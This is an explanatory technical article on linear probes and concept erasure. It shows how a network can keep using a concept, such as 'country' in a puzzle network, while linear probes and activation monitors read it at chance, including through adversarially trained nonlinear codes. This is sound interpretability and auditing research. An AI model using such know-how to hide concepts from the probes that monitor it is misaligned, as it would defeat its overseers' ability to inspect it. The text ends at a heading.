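# Linear probe accuracy and behaviour in models trained to hide a concept

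## Probes, behaviour and the four possible outcomes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a neural network's internal activations. The concept can be any labelled property of the input, such as the gender of a text's author, a word's part of speech, or whether a request is harmful. Developers use probes to monitor deployed language models. People who want a network to disregard a concept also use probes as an audit, and conclude that the network no longer has the concept if a probe can no longer detect it. That conclusion can be wrong, because the network's behaviour can still depend on the concept after the probe's accuracy has fallen to chance. The behaviour can also stop depending on the concept while a probe still detects it easily.

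### Representations and linear probes

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list for each, so each list is identified by its layer and token position. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as a vector *x*, a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, with inputs that have the concept lying further along it than inputs that lack it.

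A linear probe scores the concept by a weighted sum of the activations:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A high score means "present" and a low one "absent". Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Alain and Bengio (2016) gave these classifiers their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers, since they take readings at many places in a network without changing it.

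Their measurements also show that a probe can succeed whether or not the network has learned anything. On ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the deepest block they measured. On a small network for handwritten digits, the error also fell, from 8% to 2%, across layers whose weights were still random.

Probing studies all follow much the same procedure, which is described in the *Tutorial* from Bau Lab at Northeastern University. Researchers run labelled examples through the network, save the activations, fit the probe to them without changing the network's weights, and score it on examples held out from the fitting. The held-out examples are essential because, with 1,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, a weighted sum can almost always reproduce any labelling, even a random one, so a perfect score on the training examples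 is meaningless. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses a typical set-up, with up to 1,000 prompts per concept, split evenly where possible between prompts with and without the concept. It trains on 70% of the prompts and tests on the other 30%, using activations from the last token of each prompt at six layers.

A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one hidden layer. It can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot, so it is more sensitive than a linear probe but also more prone to memorising its training data.

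### What counts as chance

Chance is the score of a predictor that ignores the representation. It is 50% for two equally common classes and 20% for five. If nine examples in ten lack the concept, a rule that always answers "absent" scores 90%. To compare tasks with different chance levels, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) rescales accuracy *a* against chance *c* as (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) and sets negative values to zero. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.5 on a task with five equally common classes and 0.2 on a task with two.

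Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave language models prompts that paired names with task words, then probed for the word paired with one of the names. The words came from a pool of 25, so a blind guess is right 4% of the time. A guesser who knows only which eight words occur in the prompt is right 12.5% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha use 12.5% as their main baseline, because a probe that beats only 4% may have detected which words are in the prompt but not which name each belongs to.

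The AUROC avoids the problem of unequal classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr[s(x_+) > s(x_-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x_+) = s(x_-)]$$

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score unrelated to the concept has an expected AUROC of 0.5, however rare the concept is. For any measure, "at chance" means within sampling error of the value expected by chance. On 500 balanced test examples, random guessing gives an accuracy between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases.

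### Fixed and fresh probes

The result of probing a changed network depends on when the probe was trained. Researchers train a fixed probe before the change and apply it unaltered to the changed network. They train a fresh probe from scratch on the changed network's activations, after its weights have stopped changing.

A probe trained before a model is updated can perform much worse than one retrained afterwards. Duan tested unaltered probes for four safety-related concepts after routine updates to two language models. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, had little effect on the probes' performance. Fine-tuning lowered their AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Retraining the probes in 42 cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had mostly shifted the direction that represented the concept, and the old probes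 were still measuring along the original direction.

Refitting a probe does not always restore its accuracy so fully. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks and saw a fixed probe's accuracy fall from 0.864 to 0.714, while fresh probes ended at 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but the comparison does not show whether the model lost the rest of the information or it became harder for a linear probe to find. A fixed probe at chance is weak evidence that a concept has gone, so the puzzles below are serious only when a fresh probe fails.

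### Three ways to hide a concept

"Trained to hide a concept" covers three quite different procedures.

One is to penalise an encoder, the part of a network that turns input into a representation, whenever a classifier can read the concept from what it produces. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with tweets and the race, gender or age of their authors. A classifier learned to predict the attribute while the encoder learned, from the same error signal with its sign reversed, to make that classifier fail. Such a classifier is an in-training adversary, and its score differs from that of a probe that arrives afterwards. In one run the adversary for race stood at 49.0%, on data where chance was 50%. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished encoder's output, reached 56.0%. Six points may look small, but on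 a development set of 10,000 tweets it lies far outside sampling error. (Both classifiers had a hidden layer, so in the terms used here they were nonlinear.)

Another procedure trains only the model's outputs, and the representation may or may not change with them. In *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a researcher fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to include the word "surprise" in its answers whenever the user's details met a condition defined by a small decision tree over attributes such as gender, employment and education. The model learned to do so with about 99% accuracy. The researcher then fine-tuned it on ordinary answers only, until the word stopped appearing. This second round did not reward or punish any particular pattern of activations.

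The third procedure, known as concept erasure, edits a network's finished representations without retraining the network. He and colleagues consider hospitals that share vectors computed from chest X-rays instead of the images. The vectors should help diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube. Before release, the hospital can apply a formula that changes the vectors as little as possible while making the average vector the same for patients with and without a tube. On the data used to fit the formula, this ensures linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower convex loss than a constant guess.

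Each procedure directly targets either the representation or the behaviour, though an auditor might measure both. Penalising an encoder and editing its output both work against a classifier that reads the representation, and neither tests what the network then does. Training the network's outputs targets behaviour and does not test the representation. It should not be very surprising, then, when the untargeted measurement fails to change with the targeted one.

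### Probe against behaviour

Behaviour here means what the network outputs, measured without using its activations. It counts as present if the output still depends on the concept. The probe and the behavioural test each have two possible results, so together they have four possible outcomes.

Two experiments can illustrate all four outcomes. The decision-tree model covers the cases where the probe succeeds, and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) covers those where it is at chance. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the language model BERT's vectors for short biographies until linear probes for gender did no more than two points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then asked how much the labels that another classifier assigned from the edited vectors would reveal about gender.

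| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | The model says "surprise" on cue, and a probe detects the cue every time. | Further fine-tuning has removed the word, and a fresh probe still detects the cue about 90% of the time. |
| **Probe at chance** | Linear probes cannot find gender in the edited biographies, yet a classifier with four to eight output labels sorts them by gender almost perfectly. | A classifier that chooses between two professions, working from the same edited biographies, gives away very little about gender. |

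Probe accuracy and behaviour disagree in two of the four outcomes, and these need explaining. In one, the probe is at chance but the behaviour is present. In the other, the probe succeeds but the behaviour is absent.

Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately trained the leaking classifier to reveal gender, so their result shows that the split can happen, but not how often it does. The baseline for the 90% in the decision-tree experiment is 74%, the best probe's score before any fine-tuning, because the original model already represented gender, which correlates with the cue. Only the accuracy above 74% counts as having outlasted the behaviour, and it shrank with more training. After 10,000 further examples, the best layer averaged 85%. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial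 grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, but their internal representation of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps.

Whether a behaviour counts as absent also depends on the behavioural test. In a small example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the concept *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2. Answer 0 always scores higher, so the model always chooses it, and an observer who sees only that choice learns nothing about *Z*. If the observer can also see the scores, they can calculate *Z* exactly from answer 1's score.

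A behavioural test reflects the whole network, whereas in an intervention researchers alter activations at one location and watch the output. Persisting behaviour alone therefore does not show where the concept is. *Bau Lab's* four-way table compares probes with interventions, whose results can also disagree in both directions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read nesting depth from tiny models trained on brackets, yet deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the task. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), replacing certain middle-layer activations changed an image model's count of objects, although probes recovered little about the count from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely represented from information that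 later computation uses.

For a probe at chance with behaviour present, there are five candidate explanations:

- The layer holds the concept in a nonlinear code, which no weighted sum of activations can pick out but later layers can.
- The code is conditional: the concept shows up differently among examples with different task labels, and the differences cancel when a probe pools them all.
- Copies of the concept exist in other layers or positions, which is possible unless the probed activations form a bottleneck that every path from input to output must cross.
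- A proxy drives the behaviour, meaning a different feature that correlates with the concept.
- The probe is at fault, through too little data, poor training or wrong labels. (Control tasks, which give a probe meaningless labels to learn, check for the opposite fault of succeeding by memorisation.)

### Information, and information for a limited reader

Several of these explanations amount to saying that the information is there and the probe cannot get at it. Information theory makes the first half of that statement exact. The entropy *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before seeing anything, which for a fair coin is one bit. The mutual information between a representation *X* and the concept is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces that uncertainty:

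$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

The mutual information between *X* and *Z* is zero only if they are statistically independent. No computation on *X* can increase it, a result called the data processing inequality.

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could break the code, but they are useless to anyone who cannot break it. Alain and Bengio make the same point with a photograph of a lion printed as hexadecimal digits, in which nobody would recognise the lion quickly.

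Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class of permitted predictors, *V*. Each predictor *f* in the class outputs a probability for every value of *Z*, either after seeing *x* or after seeing nothing (written ∅). The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the class can achieve:

$$H_V(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](Z)\big], \qquad H_V(Z \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Z)\big]$$

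V-information is the difference between the two:

$$I_V(X \to Z) = H_V(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Z \mid X)$$

This is ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor, and the information a linear probe can extract if *V* contains only linear probes. For a balanced two-class concept, the best probe extracts 0.2 bits if its average loss is 0.8 bits, and none if its average loss is 1 bit.

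A probe can be close to chance when measured by loss but not when measured by accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a probe that always favours the correct label, but only slightly. If it gives that label a probability of 0.51 every time, its accuracy is 100% while its loss is 0.97 bits, almost as bad as guessing. This can happen only if something, such as a heavy penalty on large weights, stops the probe from scaling up its weights, which would drive the loss towards zero.

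V-information does not obey the data processing inequality, because computation can create usable information. Decoding a message, for example, makes it readable without increasing its mutual information with the plans it describes. The layers of a network can do the same, so a linear probe may find nothing at one layer and succeed a few layers later, even though no new information has entered in between. If *X* and *Z* are independent, the V-information is zero for every class of probe. The converse does not hold, since V-information can be zero for linear probes when the mutual information is anything up to *H*(*Z*).

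## What the mathematics of linear probes guarantees at chance

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a fresh linear probe cannot beat guessing at a layer if and only if the average activation vector is the same for inputs with the concept and inputs without it. The two groups can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their activations spread or how one activation varies with another, and a later layer can use any of those differences.

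### Linear guardedness and equal means

A loss function turns a probe's score and the correct label into a penalty. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy is convex, and so are squared error and the hinge loss that support vector machines use. Linear guardedness requires that no linear predictor beat the best constant guess under any such loss. Belrose and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each of three other conditions:

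- The mean of *X* is the same for every value of *Z*.
- Every component of *X* has zero covariance with *Z*.
- Every linear score has the same average for every value of *Z*.

If the concept has two values, coded 0 and 1, let *p* be the share of inputs with *Z* = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activation vectors of the two classes. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

so the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

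The proof that equal means block every linear predictor takes one line of algebra. Let *s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b* be any linear score, let *L* be any convex loss, let μ be the overall mean, and let μ_Z be the mean of the class an input belongs to. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w \cdot X + b,\, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(w \cdot \mu_Z + b,\, Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(w \cdot \mu + b,\, Z)\big]$$

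The inequality is Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex in the score, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at the average score, and because the score is linear, the average score is the score of the class mean. The equality holds because every class mean equals μ. The expression on the right is the loss from giving every input the same score, so it is at least the loss of the best constant guess.

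The converse also holds. Suppose a probe starts from the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero and an output of *p* for every input. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is −*p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is the covariance with its sign reversed. If the means differ, moving the weights slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

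In the terms of the previous section, linear probes extract zero V-information exactly when the class means are equal. This result holds for every convex loss, so it does not depend on an auditor's choice of logistic regression, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out. But equal means do not make the representation statistically independent of the concept. The proof does not apply to nonlinear probes, because a nonlinear probe's average score over a class can differ from its score at the class mean. It also does not apply to accuracy, because counting errors is not a convex loss.

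### The LEACE formula

The formula that He and colleagues apply to the shared X-ray vectors is called LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Many edits make the class means equal, including the useless one of replacing every vector with zeros. LEACE does it with the smallest mean squared change, among all edits that multiply by a fixed matrix and add a constant:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

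The computation has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean μ and multiply by *W*, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. The activations then have equal variance in every direction and no correlation with one another.
2. **Project.** Use the matrix *P* to pick out the part of the whitened vector that lies along the directions covarying with the concept. A two-valued concept has at most one such direction, and a concept with *k* values has at most *k* − 1. Erasing 18 part-of-speech tags therefore costs 17 dimensions.
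3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply that part by *W*⁺, which undoes the whitening, and subtract the result from the original vector.

(If the activations do not vary at all in some directions, Σ has no inverse, and *W* and *W*⁺ use a generalised inverse that leaves those directions alone.)

For a two-valued concept and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies. With δ = μ₁ − μ₀ for the difference between the class means,

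$$r(x) = x - \delta\, \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The formula moves every vector parallel to the line joining the two class means, by an amount that depends on one weighted sum of the vector's activations. Once the formula has been fitted to labelled data, it can be applied to inputs without their labels.

In a small example from Belrose and colleagues, an activation *x*₁ and a concept *Z* are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A second activation is their sum, *x*₂ = *x*₁ + *Z*. Because *x*₁ carries no information about *Z*, an obvious edit is to set *x*₂ to zero, which causes a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead subtracts *x*₂ − *x*₁ from *x*₂, leaving (*x*₁, *x*₁). This causes a mean squared change of only 1, because it keeps the part of *x*₂ that repeated *x*₁. In this example the edit removes the concept completely,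 since for a given *x*₁, inputs with *Z* = +1 and *Z* = −1 now have identical vectors and no probe of any kind could tell them apart.

LEACE may remove all or only part of a concept, depending on how the network stored it, and a linear probe cannot distinguish these cases afterwards. On the data used to fit LEACE, a fully trained logistic probe outputs a constant and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. He and colleagues therefore give that score no weight as evidence about leakage on new data, where the class means will differ slightly from those in the fitting sample. Testing a probe on held-out data is more informative, but one probe's failure there does not prove that the class means are equal in the wider population.

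### Two concepts with equal means

Suppose a layer has two independent activations, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The concept is whether they match.

| *a* | *b* | Do they match? | *a* + *b* | Absolute value of *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | −2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | No | 0 | 0 |

The two matching points average to (0, 0), and so do the two non-matching points. By the theorem, the best logistic probe has zero weights. It gives every input a probability of 0.5, so its loss is one bit, the same as guessing. LEACE leaves this representation unchanged because the covariance it would remove is already zero.

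The next layer can still decode the concept perfectly. A common component of neural networks is the ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Two of them are enough here:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) = |a+b|$$

The sum is 2 when the activations match and 0 when they do not, so a linear probe on the outputs of these two units would score 100%. The original pair of activations has one bit of mutual information with the concept and zero V-information for linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues draw a similar arrangement, with one cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane, to show how a classifier with four output labels can recover what a linear probe misses.

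Equal means can also hide a concept in a single activation. Suppose *x* follows a normal distribution centred on zero in both of two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in the narrow class and 3 in the wide one. The means are equal, so a linear probe again settles on a constant guess. Large values, positive or negative, nevertheless come mostly from the wide class. The two densities cross where

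$$x^2 = \tfrac{9}{4}\ln 3, \qquad |x| \approx 1.57$$

A probe that can compute |*x*| should therefore classify an activation as "wide" when |*x*| is above 1.57 and "narrow" when it is below. This rule is right for 88% of the narrow class and 60% of the wide class, or about 74% overall. No probe can do better with this activation, because the classes overlap.

*WAQS* (2026) derives the best boundary between two classes of language model activations when both are normally distributed. A linear probe suffices if the classes have the same covariance matrix, and otherwise the best boundary is quadratic. If the classes differ only in their spread, the linear part of that boundary vanishes.

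### Above chance with a single line

A constant guess has the lowest convex loss on both examples, but some linear classifier is more accurate on each. On the two-activation example, the rule "they match if *a* + *b* is greater than 1" is right for three of the four points and wrong only for (−1, −1). No line can get all four right, because any linear score has the same total over the two matching points as over the other two, and a perfect classifier would need one total to be positive and the other negative. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%. On the single-activation example, the best cut is again at 1.57, this time counting only values above it as "wide". It correctly classifies 94% of the narrow class but only 30% of the wide class, for an accuracy of about 62%.

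Training does not find these lines, because it minimises the loss. A logistic probe with the score *a* + *b* − 1 has 75% accuracy, but its average cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, against 1 bit for guessing. Its one high-confidence error adds more to the loss than the three correct answers remove. Shrinking the weights reduces the loss towards 1 bit but never below it. To find the best line, an auditor would have to minimise the number of errors directly, which is computationally hard in high dimensions.

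The gap between loss and accuracy can be much larger. Suppose every negative example sits at 0, while three-quarters of the positive examples sit at +1 and the rest at −3. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the data are linearly guarded. Yet a cut at 0.5 classifies every negative and three-quarters of the positives correctly, which gives 87.5% accuracy. If instead one positive example in a thousand sits at −999 and the others at +1, the means are still equal and the same cut is 99.95% accurate. Linear guardedness therefore does not cap the accuracy of the best linear classifier at any level below 100%, although accuracy this high requires a few enormous outliers.

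In the examples with two activations and with two normal distributions, each class is symmetrical about zero, so every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even though a single cut reaches 75% or 62% accuracy. The asymmetrical example, however, has an AUROC of 0.75 when *x* itself is the score. He and colleagues warn that equal means ensure an AUROC of 0.5 for a probe trained to its optimum on those data, but not for every linear score.

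Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness by accuracy, requiring that the best linear classifier beat the better constant answer by less than some small amount ε. The two-activation example satisfies the loss-based definition perfectly but fails this one, because the best linear classifier beats the constant answer by 25 percentage points.

The accuracy-based version limits how differently a later linear classifier can treat the two groups. For a balanced concept and a classifier that outputs yes or no, Ravfogel and colleagues add the difference between the groups' yes rates to the difference between their no rates, and prove that the total is at most 4ε. The rule "*a* + *b* is greater than 1" reaches this limit. It outputs yes for half the matching inputs and none of the others, so each difference is 0.5 and the total is 1, which is 4ε with ε = 0.25. The rule's output therefore depends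 heavily on a concept that a fully trained logistic probe cannot detect.

In practice, a probe's weights are also rarely exactly zero, because the class means in a finite sample always differ a little. The position of the fitted line is then more or less accidental. On the data with two normal distributions, a cut at 1.57 scores 62% if the labels are the right way round and 38% if they are reversed. Held-out accuracy well below 50% can therefore indicate structure that a straight line cannot capture.

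### Probes that can use curves

Quirke and Belrose (2025) extended the theorem from linear to polynomial predictors in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. A quadratic probe can use the activations, their squares, and the product of any two. It can do no better than a constant guess under convex loss if the average of each of these quantities is the same in every class. The same is true of a probe of degree *N* if the average of every product of up to *N* activations is the same in every class. The converse holds for cross-entropy, as in the linear case.

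A quadratic probe can detect both of the concepts that a linear probe misses. In the two-activation example, the product *ab* is +1 when the activations match and −1 when they differ. In the normal-distribution example, *x*² averages 1 in one class and 9 in the other.

However, a concept can also be hidden from polynomial probes of higher degree. Suppose each of *n* activations is +1 or −1, and the concept is whether an even number of them are −1. The average of every product of fewer than *n* different activations is the same in both classes, so no polynomial probe of degree below *n* can detect the concept. A layer of *n* ReLU units can still decode it from the sum of the activations, which determines how many are negative.

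Quirke and Belrose also tested whether networks would learn from the information that such edits leave behind. They edited collections of images so that every class had the same means and covariances, then trained networks from scratch to classify the edited images. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly than on the original images. Two more complex networks, Swin and ConvNeXt, learned poorly at first on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. The edit had transformed each class differently, which added new information about the class to higher-order statistics, and these networks learned to use it. An edit that defeats every quadratic probe can therefore make a concept easier for a sufficiently flexible network to learn.

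Only statistical independence between the representation and the concept guarantees that no probe can recover the concept. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) explain in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that linear erasure is proven to work only against linear probes, and that nonlinear probes can readily recover the concept afterwards. They add that existing nonlinear methods remove more in practice, but leave it uncertain whether the concept is gone or only harder to recover.

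Their own method trains an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original representation from that code and the concept's true label. They prove that if the independence and the reconstruction are both perfect, the code contains no information about the concept and all the other information in the representation. The proof assumes that this other information was already independent of the concept. Training on a finite sample may not achieve perfect independence or reconstruction.

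No set of practical probes can establish independence either. Belrose and colleagues note that a representation could, in the worst case, hold a concept in encrypted form, like the coded messages in the previous section. They conjecture that, unless one knows in detail how the data arose, no tractable edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the representation. The encrypted case matters less for a network's behaviour, because the later layers have to decode the concept to use it. If they can do so with a few hundred units, a probe of the same size and design could in principle do so too, though it would still have to find the right weights from a limited set of labelled examples.

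### A trained network that hid "country"

Constructed examples show that a concept can survive with equal means, but they don't show that a trained network would store one that way. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* provides a trained case. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small network and invited the public to work out how it stored one of its features. The network reads a short text and answers eight yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it mentions a food or a person's name. After one layer, seven of the features each correspond to a direction, and the eighth does not. The measurements below come from analyses that several entrants posted on an online forum. They describe one purpose-built network and don't show how often ordinary training has the same result.

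A ready-made language encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and a trained five-layer network then produces the eight answers. The puzzle concerns the 64 activations after the ReLU in the network's second hidden layer. One entrant trained a linear and a nonlinear probe on these activations for every feature. For seven features, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the "country" feature, which is whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987. The network answered the country question correctly about 96% of the time.

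Other entrants measured accuracy instead and found that linear probes scored 43% to 45% on "country", which is below chance. This can happen when the classes have equal means and the probe's dividing line falls by accident.

#### How the network stored it

The entrant who compared the probes then fitted a quadratic probe and examined its coefficients. Nearly all of its success came from one direction in the 64-dimensional space, close to the direction that represents "food". Along this direction, the side of the centre on which a text fell indicated whether it mentioned food, and texts that mentioned a country lay nearer the centre than texts that did not. The squared position along the food direction alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

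A correlation between the two labels cannot explain this. Among 1,500 texts, the four combinations of food and country were almost equally common, with 365 to 386 texts each. The entrant also checked whether "country" was a simple logical combination of two other features, and none of the 63 combinations matched it on more than 51.2% of texts.

A simplified version has four positions on a line. Texts that mention food but no country sit at +3, those that mention both at +1, those that mention a country but no food at −1, and those that mention neither at −3. The average position is zero whether or not a text mentions a country, but texts that mention one are less spread out, as in the narrow normal distribution. The code also resembles the matching pair of activations, because the effect of "country" depends on another feature. Mentioning a country moves a text to the left if it also mentions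 food and to the right if it does not. One entrant used this to undo the code, multiplying each text's position by +1 or −1 according to whether it mentioned food. A linear classifier's accuracy on "country" then rose from 43% to 93%.

Another entrant found a fuller, two-dimensional structure resembling a dartboard. The direction from the centre gave the combination of food and sentiment, and the distance gave the country. A probe restricted to this plane reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for one restricted to a single direction. In both accounts, the network encodes "country" by distance from a centre.

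#### Evidence that the network used it

To test whether the network used this code, the same entrant changed each text's distance from the centre of the dartboard, kept its direction and the other 62 dimensions fixed, and ran the rest of the network. Moving texts without a country inwards changed the network's answer to "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it in 99.2%. The answers to the other seven questions changed in about 1% of cases.

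In a further test, the entrant gave every text the same average position in the plane. The network's accuracy on "country" fell to 50.1%, while its accuracy on the other features fell by at most two percentage points. So the network used this code, and the rest of the layer had no other copy it could use. A third entrant searched the layer for a single coordinate that controlled the network's answer on "country", and found that swapping its value between texts changed that answer.

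The next layer decoded the distance much as two ReLU units decode |*a* + *b*|. Each of its 16 most important units for this feature responded to texts on the outer side of a line across the dartboard, and the lines were set at different angles around the centre. The sum of the units' outputs approximated the distance from the centre, and a linear probe at that layer was right about 96% of the time.

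A linear probe would also have succeeded just before the second layer's ReLU. At that point, 53 of the 64 units had negative values for almost every text, and a linear probe on those units alone predicted "country" with 98.1% accuracy. The ReLU turned their negative values into zeros, which deleted the linear copy. The copy based on distance was already present and survived almost unchanged. An auditor's conclusion about this network would therefore depend on whether they measured before or after the ReLU.

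#### Attempts to build other codes

Belrose and colleagues had left open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would adopt a nonlinear code to get round it. One of the puzzle's tasks was to train a network with a stranger representation than the original. An entrant did so by penalising the network whenever a linear adversary used during training could detect "country" in two activations set aside for it. The linear AUROC fell to 0.519 while the nonlinear AUROC was 0.974, and the network still answered the country question correctly 94.9% of the time. Although nobody had specified a shape for the code, the network learned to place texts with a country in two separate clumps, with the other texts in a band between them. The two clumps roughly balanced, so the mean activations for texts with and without a country were nearly equal.

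Another entrant trained a network to use a conditional code, in which three other features determined which of eight activations held the answer for "country". The network reached 98.9% accuracy on the feature, compared with 63.6% for a linear probe on the whole layer and about 99% for a quadratic probe. Even this elaborate code could therefore be read without a very powerful probe.

Another attempt found it harder to hide a concept from linear probes across a whole layer. The entrants trained a network to represent sentiment as a ring, with positive texts around a circle and negative ones at its centre, using two dimensions of a layer that also represented the other features. The ring formed, and distance from its centre predicted sentiment with 98% accuracy. A linear probe on all 64 activations still reached 93%, because linear traces of sentiment remained in the other dimensions. Stronger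 adversarial pressure to remove those traces damaged the whole layer.

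## What persisting behaviour proves about a bottleneck

BlueDot's puzzle network answered the country question correctly about 96% of the time, although a linear probe on its second layer did no better than chance. Everything that reached the output had passed through that layer's 64 activations, so the activations must have held enough information about "country" to support the correct answers. The same argument gives a minimum for the amount of information in any bottleneck.

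### The data processing inequality

Let *X* be the activations in a bottleneck and *Ŷ* the network's output. The later layers compute *Ŷ* from *X* alone, possibly with some random sampling that is unrelated to the input. Anyone who already has *X* therefore learns nothing more about the concept *Z* from *Ŷ*, so *I*(*Ŷ*; *Z* | *X*) = 0. One can add up the information that *X* and *Ŷ* give together in either order:

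$$I(X;Z) + I(\hat Y;Z\mid X) = I(\hat Y;Z) + I(X;Z\mid \hat Y)$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative. This leaves the data processing inequality, *I*(*Ŷ*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*).

Suppose a concept has two equally common values, so that its entropy is one bit, and the network's behaviour matches it 95% of the time. Someone who sees the behaviour is then uncertain only about whether this is one of the 5% of cases in which it is wrong. Writing *h*(*e*) for the entropy of an event with probability *e*,

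$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; I(\hat Y;Z) \;\ge\; 1 - h(0.05) \;\approx\; 1 - 0.29 \;=\; 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

The bottleneck holds at least 0.71 bits about the concept, whatever a linear probe scores there. The bound falls quickly as the behaviour becomes less reliable:

| How often behaviour matches a balanced concept | Minimum information in the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
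| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

For an unbalanced concept, *H*(*Z*) replaces the one bit in the bound. If one example in ten has the concept, *H*(*Z*) is 0.47 bits, and a 95% match implies only 0.18 bits. A 90% match implies no information, because always answering "absent" achieves it. Sampling error also affects the bound. On 500 test examples, an observed 95% match is compatible with a true rate of 93%, which lowers the bound for a balanced concept to 0.63 bits.

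In the puzzle network, texts with and without a country were about equally common, so an accuracy of 96% implies at least 0.76 bits of information about whether a text has a country. A different toy network, from 2026, kept using a feature that a logistic probe at the audited layer barely detected (AUROC 0.62).

The later layers are in effect a nonlinear probe that training has already fitted. An auditor could run them on *X* and assign their answer a probability of 0.95. The average loss would be 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing, so 0.71 bits is also a lower bound on the V-information for any class of probes that includes this one.

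Persisting behaviour doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because a proxy could produce the same behaviour. Consider a network that diagnoses collapsed lungs from chest X-rays but responds only to chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. If the tube and the diagnosis agree in 95% of test patients, the network's answers will match the diagnosis 95% of the time. The bottleneck will then hold at least 0.71 bits of information about collapsed lungs, even if it represents only the tube. To find out which one the network uses, a tester needs patients in whom the two differ. In a test set where tubes are equally common with and without a collapsed lung, this network's accuracy would drop to 50% and the lower bound on information would drop to zero.

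### Why linear probes escape the inequality

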